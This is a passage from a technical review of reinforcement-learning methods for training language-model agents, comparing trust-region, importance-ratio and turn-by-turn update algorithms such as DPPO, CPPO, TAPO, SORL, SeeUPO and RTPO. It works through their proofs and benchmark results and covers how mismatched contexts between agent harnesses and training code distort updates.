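Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters on competition maths, and two smaller models on chat preferences. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores in the main comparisons. In all these tasks, the model gives a single response.

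They also prove that the error is at most four times the total variation summed over the response's tokens, averaged over responses from the old policy. For a 4,096-token response, this bound is below 1 only if the average total variation per token is under 0.00006. DPPO doesn't guarantee this, because it limits the total variation at each token but not the sum.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the interaction between early and late tokens. In their bound, the weight on a change at token $t$ is proportional to $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come. Their method, CPPO, adds two rules to DPPO:

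- The limit on each token is strictest at the start of the response and 25% looser at the end.
- A running average tracks how far the policy has moved over the tokens so far. Once it passes a budget, the next tokens get a smaller allowance.

For one of their models, the settings make the bound about eight times smaller than DPPO's. It still grows with the square of the length, and at 8,000 tokens it is over 350,000. The experiments therefore have to carry the argument. They compare the methods on three years of the AIME maths competition, with single answers of up to 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 for the largest model. The scores are percentages:

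| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| TRM, largest divergence | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM, average divergence | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Dropping responses based on their single worst token worked poorly on the largest model, which also had the longest responses. This fits the length problem but could also have other causes, such as a threshold that doesn't suit this model. CPPO beat DPPO in all four columns, with both using the same measure of change and the same basic threshold. When Mao and colleagues assigned the same token limits to random positions, the score fell, so the order of the limits matters, not just their variety.

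These are the best validation scores during training, which overstates the performance of every method, especially unstable ones. Mao and colleagues didn't test any agents, but the case for protecting early tokens should be stronger for them, since an early turn can determine which files or pages the agent sees.

### Multiplying the ratios

The direct way to correct the distribution of states is to multiply the earlier ratios. The environment's replies are equally likely under both policies, so only the model's own tokens count. This assumes that the training code scores each token on the context the model actually saw. At token $t$, the full weight is

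$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \rho_i.$$

In the two-turn example, the lookup and the careful answer after it each have a ratio of $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$. The surrogate gives the second turn a weight of 1.4, but the correct weight is the product of both ratios, $1.4 \times 1.4 = 1.96$.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu et al., 2026) derives this weight from the exact gradient. The formula multiplies the weight by the new policy's advantage, but the recorded reward also depends on what the old policy did after the action. For instance, the average reward after a lookup is 0.90 in the old data but would be 0.92 under the new policy. Correcting this difference also requires the ratios for later actions.

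The bigger problem is noise. Over a 10,000-token trajectory, the product of the ratios is about 22,000 if every ratio is 1.001 and about 0.00005 if every ratio is 0.999, so a few trajectories dominate the batch.

Cai and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. A trajectory's weight is the product of its $t$ ratios, and its variance is $e^{t\sigma^2} - 1$. If the ratios typically differ from 1 by 3%, this variance is about 8,000 after 10,000 tokens. A typical trajectory then has a weight of about 0.01 and contributes almost nothing to the estimate, while rare, enormous weights keep the average at exactly 1.

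The TAPO method takes the $t$-th root of the product of the ratios so far, which is their geometric mean. Its clipping range narrows along the response, from 0.2 at the first token to less than 0.001 at the last, because an average of many ratios varies less.

Taking the root makes training stable, but it also removes the correction. The product of 10,000 ratios of 1.001 is about 22,000, but their geometric mean is only 1.001. In the two-turn example, the geometric mean of 1.4 and 1.4 is 1.4, the same weight that the ordinary surrogate uses. TAPO therefore doesn't close the gap in the state distribution, although the paper claims that it does. It smooths the ratios and limits the average change more tightly as the response gets longer, which can still be useful.

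Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from 2025, takes the geometric mean over the whole response and gives every token that one ratio. Its clipping range is very narrow, about 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. Cai and colleagues compared these methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, with single answers of up to 20,000 tokens and eight updates per batch. The scores are averages over four maths and four programming benchmarks, in percent:

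| Method | Ratio for each token | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Its own | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| GSPO | Mean over the response | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| DPPO | Its own, with a limit on probability change | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| TAPO | Mean up to that token | 41.0 | 58.6 |

The raw product was highly unstable in their tests, and removing extreme values didn't prevent a collapse. The geometric mean also failed with GRPO's fixed clipping range, so the narrowing range matters too. RIPO, another recent method that uses only token ratios, scored 40.5 and 57.2, so little of TAPO's lead can be attributed to its treatment of earlier tokens.

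### One ratio per turn

A single ratio for the whole trajectory works poorly for agents. Suppose an agent writes twenty turns of equal length, and updates have raised the probability of every token in one turn by 20% and left the other turns unchanged. The geometric mean of the token ratios over the trajectory is 1.009, which is above GSPO's limit. If the attempt succeeded, all twenty turns stop contributing to the gradient, including the nineteen that haven't changed.

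In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) instead take the geometric mean within each turn, so only the changed turn would have a ratio of 1.2. They first examined a failed PPO run in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer questions by searching. Most of the tokens that PPO clipped were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search query. After about 250 updates, the model stopped following the format, its searches failed and its success rate collapsed. A single maths answer can't fail this way because it contains nothing that has to be executed.

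Using one ratio per turn made the gradients smaller by several orders of magnitude, but success still dropped sharply at times. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues therefore add a second part to their method, which they call SORL. They write PPO's gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{PPO}} = g_{\text{unclipped}} - C,$$

where $g_{\text{unclipped}}$ is the gradient without clipping and $C$ is the *clipping bias*, the part that clipping removes. A large $C$ suggests that the policy has moved far from the one that produced the batch. SORL divides the update by the length of $C$ whenever that is greater than 1. This shortens the step without changing its direction.

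$C$ is an incomplete warning sign because it leaves out tokens with a negative advantage and a very high ratio, which can make the gradient explode. However, the gradient and $C$ tended to grow together in the runs that Li, Elmahdy and colleagues measured.

SORL is the only one of these methods whose main tests use multi-turn agents. On two sets of search questions, PPO improved quickly and then collapsed, while the SORL version of PPO stayed stable. On one of the sets, GRPO and GSPO became unstable, and GSPO got worse late in training. The SORL version of GRPO stayed stable on that set. These GRPO results are averages over three runs.

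On medical questions with a search tool, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.6% with GSPO, 53.9% with the SORL version of PPO and 55.3% with the SORL version of GRPO. The SORL version of GRPO keeps ordinary token ratios, so its lead is evidence for the smaller steps, not for using one ratio per turn. Evidence for the per-turn ratio comes from Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, who report that PPO was stronger and more stable with one ratio per turn than with one per trajectory.

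In another experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained asynchronously on maths problems with single answers. PPO got much worse late in training, even though the optimizer limited the size of each gradient. The SORL version kept improving and finished above GSPO.

### When generation and training software disagree

Two programs can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. Developers usually generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another program, such as PyTorch FSDP. The programs store numbers at different precision and add them in different orders, which changes the rounding.

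The differences are usually tiny, but they can be large in *mixture-of-experts* models, which process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which ones process the token. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a case where the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the training software gives it 0.001, so the ratio is about 0.001 before any update. If the two probabilities were swapped, the ratio would be 900. Making a single update per batch therefore doesn't guarantee that every ratio is 1.

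A common workaround is to recompute the old probabilities with the training software and clip against those. The ratios then start at exactly 1, but only because the calculation ignores the mismatch with the generation software. Qi and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable method should eventually reach 100%. DPPO got nearly all of them right using the probabilities from generation, but a version using recomputed probabilities collapsed. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about a quarter.

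They then looked for the smallest change that would stabilize training without clipping, and found it was enough to block updates that penalized a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 since generation. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. Li, Liu and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which a penalized token has a very high ratio. Both could be real problems, since the experiments used different models and settings.

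The mismatch may affect agents more than these tests suggest. Qi and colleagues found that ratios vary most for improbable tokens, and the *SimpleTIR* experiments linked tool output to improbable tokens in later turns.

### Clipping without importance ratios

Yao and colleagues argue that importance ratios hardly matter and that clipping does most of the work. They derive REINFORCE with a group baseline without assuming anything about where the data came from:

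1. Start with the goal of maximizing reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\tau}$.
2. For this best policy, $R(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$ has the same value for every response. Any two responses can therefore test whether a policy is the best one.
3. Define a loss as the squared difference between these values, added up over all pairs in the group.
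4. Take one gradient step from $\pi_t$, where the logarithms are zero. The result is each response's reward minus the group average, multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability.

The same steps work for an agent if we replace each response with a whole trajectory, because the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio. Yao and colleagues point out that the derivation doesn't guarantee that training on old data will produce a good policy. Even when the loss has the right minimum, a single step on unbalanced data can move the policy in the wrong direction.

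They give an example with three actions that earn 0, 0.8 and 1. The old policy chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. The pushes on the three actions are then

$$0.3 \times (-0.58) = -0.174, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042.$$

If training keeps using this data, the policy settles on the second action because it was common, although the third is better. With fresh data, the average reward would rise above 0.8 and the second action would start to get a negative score.

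The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged requires samples from the current policy. With samples from an older policy and no importance ratios, lowering the baseline changes the expected gradient, pushing the current policy toward whatever the older one wrote. This can be a useful way to limit drift.

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with data of different ages. GRPO did about equally well with and without the ratios, as long as the clipping rule stayed in place, while plain REINFORCE collapsed. Without the ratios, widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning, and training stayed stable except when all the data came from the initial model. Tests with a 3-billion-parameter model on single tool calls gave similar results.

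The ratios unsurprisingly made little difference with the narrow range, since most of them changed a token's weight by less than 20%. The other experiments also suggest that limiting the policy's movement matters more than reweighting the data. In Qi and colleagues' tests, ratios without such a limit led to collapse, and TAPO improved on GRPO without really correcting the distribution of states. It is less clear whether clipping alone would be enough for twenty-turn agents, because short maths solutions and single tool calls leave little room for the states to drift.

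## Updating the turns in reverse order

PPO and GRPO update all the turns of a trajectory together, so they score the first turn by how well the agent handled the later ones before the update. Their surrogate objective also ignores how changes at different turns interact. An algorithm can address both problems by updating one turn at a time, starting with the last.

Hu, Fu and colleagues at Alibaba built SeeUPO (February 2026) on this idea. It relies on *backward induction*, the standard way to solve a game with a known end. This method finds the best last move in every position, then the best second-to-last move given those, and so on back to the start. In the two-turn example, a careful answer is best after either first move. A lookup is then worth 0.95 and a guess 0.35, so the agent should look the fact up.

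SeeUPO treats each turn as a separate decision-maker, and all of them share the trajectory's reward. A training step works as follows:

1. Sample a group of trajectories for each task, and give each one a score $M$, its reward minus the group's average.
2. Sort the outputs by turn, with empty placeholders where a trajectory ended early.
3. Run a clipped PPO-style update on the outputs from the last turn, with $M$ as the advantage.
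4. Multiply each trajectory's $M$ by the new probability of its last output divided by the old one.
5. Go back one turn and repeat with the new $M$.

For a task with $T$ turns and group average $\bar R$, the scores are

$$M_{T+1} = R - \bar R, \qquad M_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}\, M_{t+1}.$$

The update at turn $t$ uses the multiplier $M_{t+1}$, which reweights old trajectories to match how often they would occur if the agent already used the updated policy for the later turns.

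### One pass through the two-turn example

Every choice starts with a probability of 0.5, and the clipping limit is 0.2. With a large batch, maximizing the clipped objective at turn 2 raises the probability of a careful answer from 0.5 to 0.6 after both a lookup and a guess. Careful answers therefore get a multiplier of 1.2 and hasty ones 0.8:

| Trajectory | Average score at turn 2 | Multiplier | Average score passed to turn 1 |
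|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, careful | +0.35 | 1.2 | +0.42 |
| Lookup, hasty | +0.25 | 0.8 | +0.20 |
| Guess, careful | −0.25 | 1.2 | −0.30 |
| Guess, hasty | −0.35 | 0.8 | −0.28 |

Lookups now average $+0.31$ and guesses $-0.29$, relative to the old average success rate of 60%. These figures are correct for the updated agent, which succeeds 91% of the time after a lookup and 31% after a guess. The turn-1 update then raises the lookup probability to 0.6, and the success rate reaches 67%.

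Updating both turns at once would also have given 67%, because a careful answer helps equally after a lookup and after a guess. The order matters when the best first move depends on how well the agent handles the second turn. Suppose a hasty answer after a lookup succeeds only 15% of the time, while a guess succeeds 60% of the time however the agent writes its answer. Lookups then succeed 55% of the time at first, less often than guesses, so an ordinary update makes them rarer. SeeUPO first raises the probability of a careful answer after a lookup to 60%, which raises the success rate of lookups to 63%, and then makes lookups more common.

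The benefit here is small. SeeUPO raises success from 57.5% to 61.8%, while a simultaneous update raises it to 61.2% and would start favouring lookups on the next batch anyway.

### Which methods have a convergence guarantee

Hu, Fu and colleagues say that a method converges if the expected reward never falls from one update to the next and eventually reaches its best possible value. They classify the main methods like this:

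| Advantage estimate | Update rule | Converges over one turn | Converges over several turns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Clipped, per token | Yes | Yes | PPO |
| Group average | Clipped, per token | No | No | GRPO |
| Group average | REINFORCE, whole outputs | Yes | No | RLOO |
| Group average | Clipped, whole outputs | Yes, without dividing by the group's standard deviation | No | GSPO |
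| Group average | Clipped, one turn at a time | – | Yes | SeeUPO |

RLOO is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other responses as the baseline. The "no" for RLOO over several turns conflicts with a theorem in the same paper that REINFORCE with a group average converges over any finite number of turns if rewards are undiscounted. The paper's reason for the "no" is that this condition is hard to meet over several turns.

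Undiscounted rewards are common. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses them on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, where attempts can run past 30 turns. SeeUPO's formulas contain no discount either.

The "yes" answer for PPO assumes a perfect critic. The paper also bounds the bias in the advantage estimates when the critic is imperfect. Without discounting and with $\lambda < 1$, the bound is twice the critic's largest error. If that error is 0.05, the bound is 0.10, which is twice the advantage of a careful answer in the original example. However, part of the bias acts as a baseline and is harmless.

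The "no" entries for GRPO and GSPO rest on the flawed argument that a group baseline can make a clipped update lower the expected reward. The failure of one method of proof does not show that the algorithms fail. A fairer table would attach a condition to every "yes" and give RLOO a conditional "yes" too. SeeUPO would then no longer be the only method without a critic that has a guarantee over several turns.

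### Gaps in SeeUPO's proof

SeeUPO's guarantee comes from a framework for teams of cooperating agents that update one after another. In general, the framework guarantees only a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can improve the result by changing its behaviour alone. Such an equilibrium can perform poorly. In the modified example, an agent that always guesses, and would answer hastily if it looked something up, succeeds 60% of the time. Changing only the first turn lowers this to 15%, and changing only the second has no effect, although changing both would raise it to 95%.

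Hu, Fu and colleagues argue that reverse order avoids such traps, because the policy for the last turn is already optimal when the first turn is updated. But the last turn is trained only on histories in the data, which include no lookups because this agent never looks anything up. The proof holds only if every history keeps occurring. A language model rarely gives an output zero probability, but if it looks something up once in a thousand attempts, then with eight attempts per task, only about one task in 125 will include a lookup.

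The proof also leaves out the environment's replies. Its histories contain only the task and the agent's outputs, and the reward is a fixed function of them. That loses nothing if the same action always gets the same reply. A search engine or a user may reply differently each time, and then the best next output depends on the reply. With a single reward at the end, backward induction can handle this by averaging:

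$$V^*(h_t) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t} P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)\, V^*(h_t, a_t, o_t).$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of a history if the agent plays as well as possible from there. The agent can choose its output but not the reply, so the formula maximizes over outputs and averages over replies. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the multiplier stays the same and this gap looks repairable.

A harder problem is that the proof assumes the policy at each turn can change independently, while a language model uses the same weights at every turn. After SeeUPO has updated turn 2 and computed the multiplier, the update to turn 1 can change the policy at turn 2 again. Hu, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory calls for separate policies, but say that a large network has the capacity to behave differently at different turns.

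That is plausible, since the network sees a different context each time, but Xu and colleagues found that turns can be hard to separate. When they rewarded randomness more strongly in early turns than in late ones, the randomness of both stayed almost the same as when they rewarded it equally. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how random the outputs are, not which actions the agent prefers.

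The multiplier may also be too weak in practice. Hu, Fu and colleagues compute each turn's ratio "in a manner similar to GSPO", as a geometric mean over tokens. As in TAPO, this mean stays close to 1 even when the whole output has become much more likely, so the earlier turn would receive very little information about the later one.

### SeeUPO's results

Hu, Fu and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter models on AppWorld and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of calling software functions correctly. They stopped each attempt after at most 10 steps and sampled eight attempts per task in training. The figures are average success rates over four attempts per test task, in percent:

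| Method | AppWorld, Qwen2.5 | AppWorld, Qwen3 | BFCL v4, Qwen2.5 | BFCL v4, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.8 | 20.2 | 25.5 | 40.3 |
| PPO | 40.8 | 35.1 | 44.8 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 35.5 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 44.5 |
| GSPO | 24.1 | 32.9 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| SeeUPO | 50.9 | 63.6 | 55.3 | 58.0 |

These gains are large, and on AppWorld with Qwen2.5, SeeUPO also trained steadily while GRPO and GSPO collapsed. However, the comparison with GSPO is not quite fair, because all methods used a clipping limit of 0.2. This is so much wider than GSPO's usual range that GSPO had almost no clipping.

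The extra updates make each training step longer. On AppWorld with Qwen3, a step took 5,462 seconds with SeeUPO and 2,938 with GRPO. Averaged over both benchmarks, SeeUPO's steps took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO's. PPO's steps were also shorter than SeeUPO's, but PPO needed 16 GPUs instead of 8, so SeeUPO used less GPU time per step.

To test the theory, Hu, Fu and colleagues varied the order of the updates with Qwen3:

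| Update order | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn first | 63.6 | 58.0 |
| First turn first | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| Random | 33.3 | 51.3 |

Updating the turns in reverse order did best, but forward order kept about 70% of the gain over GRPO on both benchmarks. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the reverse order, perhaps from updating the turns separately. Random order scored below GRPO on AppWorld, which fits poorly with the theory because the framework's guarantee of steady improvement also covers random orders.

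The guarantee also doesn't predict which ways of normalizing scores work. SeeUPO normally divides all scores in a batch by their standard deviation. Without this step, it reached 39.9% on AppWorld instead of 63.6%, although the theory treats the two versions as equivalent. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation breaks the guarantee but gave 62.4%. Either numerical details matter a great deal here or results vary widely between runs, and the paper reports no repeated training runs that would show which.

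### RTPO: trying each turn again

SeeUPO reuses old trajectories and adjusts their scores. RTPO, which Li, Cao and colleagues introduced in August 2026, collects new ones at every stage:

1. Run the agent on a task and save a snapshot of the environment before each turn. This trajectory, called the *trunk*, only supplies starting points, and the agent doesn't train on it.
2. Restore the snapshot from before the last turn, sample at least two new outputs there, and continue each attempt to the end. These attempts are *siblings*.
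3. Score each sibling by its reward minus the siblings' average, and run a PPO update on the tokens of that turn only.
4. Load the new weights into the generation software, go back one turn and repeat.

All siblings start from the same state, so the upstream effect disappears. When RTPO reaches the first turn, the updated agent plays out the rest of the task. In the modified example, RTPO would measure the new 63% success rate of lookups by running them, without any multiplier.

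With two siblings, including each one's own reward in the average halves the expected gradient without changing its direction. A bigger drawback is that two siblings often have the same outcome, so the agent learns nothing from them. In one of Li, Cao and colleagues' experiments, about 90% of siblings got a score of zero.

### What RTPO's theorems require

The main theorem says that training the turns in reverse order converges to the best policy. Unlike SeeUPO's proof, it includes the environment's random replies. It also states its conditions openly:

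- There are finitely many states and outputs, and the algorithm stores a separate value for each combination.
- Training visits every reachable state infinitely often and keeps trying every output there, while the agent gradually settles on the best one.
- The step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and rewards are bounded.
- Once a later turn has finished training, it stays fixed.
- The context contains everything that matters for later decisions.

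This analysis describes an algorithm that fills in a table of values, whereas RTPO runs PPO updates on a neural network. Li, Cao and colleagues call the analysis an idealized counterpart and say it does not prove global convergence for neural networks in general. They add a version for networks that can represent the best policy, but its proof assumes that gradient descent finds that policy. Standard results for objectives of this kind guarantee only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, which may be far from the best one.

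RTPO leaves the tokens of "frozen" turns out of later updates, but the agent's behaviour at those turns can still change because all turns share the same weights. Sampling fresh continuations helps, because each stage at least starts from returns that reflect the agent's current behaviour.

According to another theorem, these continuations give unbiased estimates of the current policy's return-to-go, with no importance ratios for the later turns. The theorem's further claim that noise falls as the later turns improve is true only if the success rate $p$ moves away from 50%. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is $p(1-p)$, so an improvement from 10% to 50% raises it from 0.09 to 0.25.

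### RTPO's results and cost

Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a Python tool, in up to three turns, and on search questions, in up to six. All methods had the same total budget, equal to 16 trajectories per task. The scores are accuracy on the six maths sets and F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, on the last two:

| Test set | Untrained | GRPO | SeeUPO | RTPO |
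|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| MATH500 | 51.0 | 82.3 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| OlympiadBench maths | 24.3 | 50.7 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 64.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.8 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| Average | 37.0 | 53.7 | 57.7 | 61.7 |

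The abstract gives RTPO's improvements over GRPO and SeeUPO as 21.50% and 10.76%, but these figures divide the gaps by the untrained model's score. Divided by the scores of GRPO and SeeUPO instead, the gains are 14.8% and 6.9%. The largest gain over SeeUPO in maths, on AIME 2024, amounts to four more problems out of 30. The table also provides some support for SeeUPO from another team, since SeeUPO beat GRPO on all eight sets, though by only four points on average.

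Part of RTPO's lead comes from training on exactly the context the agent had, which the other methods did not do. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter model, where every method used the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four maths sets, compared with 76.3% for SeeUPO and 78.2% for ARPO, a method that branches after tool calls when the model is uncertain.

Fresh continuations seem to help on long searches. Li, Cao and colleagues compared them with old continuations corrected by a limited importance ratio. On three sets of hard search questions, the fresh version found answers to 64 of 403 questions and the old version found 44. On a fourth set, the fresh version found answers to 254 of 2,096 questions and the old version found 261.

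RTPO beat SeeUPO most clearly on $\tau^3$-Airline, a simulated airline service desk where the agent changes bookings in a database. Li, Cao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks. SeeUPO's success in training fell from 31% at step 10 to under 1% at step 40, and it failed every test task. Hu, Fu and colleagues report much steadier training, but the model here was much smaller and the training set was tiny. RTPO's success in training also fell, from a peak of 56% to 41%. On 20 test tasks with four attempts each, RTPO succeeded in 14 of 80 attempts, compared with 13 for Tree-GRPO, another branching method, and 9 for GRPO.

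RTPO used 41% more GPU time than GRPO in this experiment. When Li, Cao and colleagues gave both methods about the same GPU time, each succeeded in 9 of 80 attempts. RTPO solved 7 of the 20 tasks at least once, and GRPO solved 5.

The amount of sampling grows quickly with the length of the trunk. For a trunk of twenty turns, two siblings per turn require sampling 440 turns, compared with 160 for an ordinary group of eight trajectories, and the agent trains on only 40 of them. RTPO also depends on which states the trunk reaches. If the agent makes a fatal mistake early in the trunk, all later siblings fail and the agent learns nothing from them. Li, Cao and colleagues did not test RTPO with the turns in forward order, so it is unclear how much the reverse order contributes to its results.

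## Training on a different context from the one the model saw

Policy-gradient training needs the log-probability of each output given the text the model saw before producing it. In the derivation, this text was the full history $h_t$, but many agents see a shortened or reformatted version, the context $c_t = \phi(h_t)$, where $\phi$ is whatever the software does to the history. If $\phi$ follows fixed rules, it is part of the environment, and the derivation still holds with $c_t$ in place of $h_t$. The update is wrong when the training code computes log-probabilities given text other than $c_t$.

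### How agent software changes the text

A *harness* is the program that runs an agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. It builds each prompt, carries out the tool calls and decides when to stop. Harnesses exchange text messages with the model, while training works on tokens, and the two can come apart in several ways:

- **Shortening.** *The Complexity Trap* (2025) describes two common rules. One in that paper replaces every tool output older than a fixed number of turns with a placeholder, and the other has a language model summarize the history.
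- **Chat templates.** A chat template turns a list of messages into one string. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, found that the template for Qwen models can remove a marker from the model's earlier reasoning. Some templates remove the reasoning itself.
- **Re-tokenization.** The model may write "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". The harness sends the word back as text, and the tokenizer splits it into "hav" and "ing".
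- **Rewritten tool calls.** The harness may repair the spacing or brackets of a tool call before storing it.
- **Subagents.** The harness may start a helper with its own prompt, so that the helper never sees the main conversation.

*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, warns that if the trainer later rebuilds one long sequence from the messages, the update is for "a trajectory that never occurred".

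### An unchanged policy that seems to have moved

Li, Cao and colleagues analyse this error in their paper on RTPO. Their formula compares the importance ratio that results from training on the full history with the correct one:

$$\rho^{\text{flat}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid \phi(h_t))}, \qquad \rho^{\text{true}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \phi(h_t))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid \phi(h_t))}.$$

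Suppose the agent in the two-turn example has looked the fact up, and the harness has cut the page down to a few lines. Given those lines, the model answers carefully with probability 0.5. Given the whole page, the same model would do so with probability 0.65. Before any update, the flat ratio is already $0.65/0.5 = 1.3$ for a careful answer and $0.35/0.5 = 0.7$ for a hasty one. Treat each answer as a single token, and let PPO clip at 0.8 and 1.2:

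| Answer | Outcome | Flat ratio | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Success | 1.3 | None, because of clipping |
| Careful | Failure | 1.3 | Discourages careful answers |
| Hasty | Success | 0.7 | Encourages hasty answers |
| Hasty | Failure | 0.7 | None, because of clipping |

Everything that survives clipping pushes toward hasty answers, although careful ones succeed more often.

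Whether the flat ratio is biased, as Li, Cao and colleagues say, depends on which policy one wants to improve. Without clipping, it is the right correction for a policy that reads the full history, and in the example it gives that policy's exact gradient at this turn, $0.65 \times 0.35 \times 0.10 = 0.023$. But the agent in use still reads the shortened page, so it benefits only to the extent that the improvement transfers through the shared weights.

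Training code that recomputes the old probabilities on the full history has a less visible problem. Every ratio then starts at 1, but the baseline no longer cancels. Half of the sampled answers are careful, while the policy in the gradient would write 65% of them carefully, so the one-line proof does not apply. Against the group average of 0.6, careful and hasty answers after a lookup score $+0.35$ and $+0.25$, and the expected update is

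$$0.5 \times 0.35 \times 0.35 - 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.65 = -0.02,$$

which again favours hasty answers. With the state's own value as the baseline, it would be $+0.025$.

Li, Cao and colleagues measured the mismatch as the geometric mean of the token ratios between training and generation. For GRPO on maths, the mean started at about 0.89 and rose to 0.97 after 30 steps. On search questions, SeeUPO and GRPO both started at about 0.80 and reached only 0.89 and 0.83 respectively after 14 steps. A mean of 0.80 is a large mismatch, because over 100 tokens the ratios multiply to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. RTPO, which trains on the recorded context, stayed at 1.0 on both tasks.

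### How much re-tokenization matters

Re-tokenization can change the training update even when it leaves the text unchanged. Dong and Qin (2026) measured this effect in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* by splitting some tokens in two. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model learning three-digit addition, splitting one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of eight responses. With one split per response, splitting the earliest suitable token moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. The changes were partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they may not average out.

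Dong and Qin prove that reweighting cannot in general fix this, at least in a simplified model that stores a separate table of probabilities for each tokenization. The trainer therefore has to keep the original tokens.

In practice, re-tokenization changes very few tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded responses from four models, up to 5.2% of responses changed, but never more than 0.08% of tokens. The lowest rate at which they measured an effect on updates was nearly forty times higher. They also trained 18 pairs of models on stored responses, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, but its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from $-1.2$ to 3.8. Changing the order of the data alone produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

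Re-applying a chat template or rewriting a tool call looks more worrying because it usually changes the text as well. In Dong and Qin's constructed test cases, re-applying the template preserved the text in 2 of 6 cases, and rewriting the tool call preserved it in none of 9.

*AT²PO* (2026) attributes unstable training of a 4-billion-parameter search agent to re-tokenization and recommends keeping the original tokens. Either its software altered many more tokens than Dong and Qin found, or something else changed too. Keeping the original tokens takes little enough effort that developers can do it without knowing which explanation is right.

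### Recording every call

The repair is to train on a record of what the model actually read and wrote:

1. Place a proxy, a relay server, between the harness and the model.
2. For every call, store the exact input tokens, the output tokens and the probability of each output token.
3. When the attempt ends, give every call the attempt's reward.
4. Compute the gradient of each output using only its own recorded input.

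The update then estimates

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid c_i) \Big],$$

where $i$ runs over all the calls. This includes calls by subagents that share the trained weights. A subagent that runs on a different, frozen model counts as part of the environment.

Microsoft's Agent Lightning 1.0, released in 2026, works this way with existing harnesses, so a developer can point the harness at the proxy instead of rewriting the agent inside the training software. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, hosted on Hugging Face, extends the idea to training one open model inside several harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes software that lets developers run the same tasks in different harnesses and sandboxes.

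Mathematically, the harness is another part of the task that the agent cannot change. It still makes sense to compare attempts only with others from the same harness, because averaging over easier and harder harnesses adds noise, just as averaging over different states does.

If several calls in an attempt have the same prompt, Agent Lightning keeps only the last and treats the others as network failures. This would be wrong for a harness that resends the prompt after an unreadable output. Training would then never penalize the unreadable outputs, much as when a filter drops void turns.

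### The cost of separate calls

Training on each call separately repeats a lot of work, because every prompt contains the earlier turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, twenty calls come to about 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for one continuous sequence. He and colleagues discuss three ways to reduce this repeated work.

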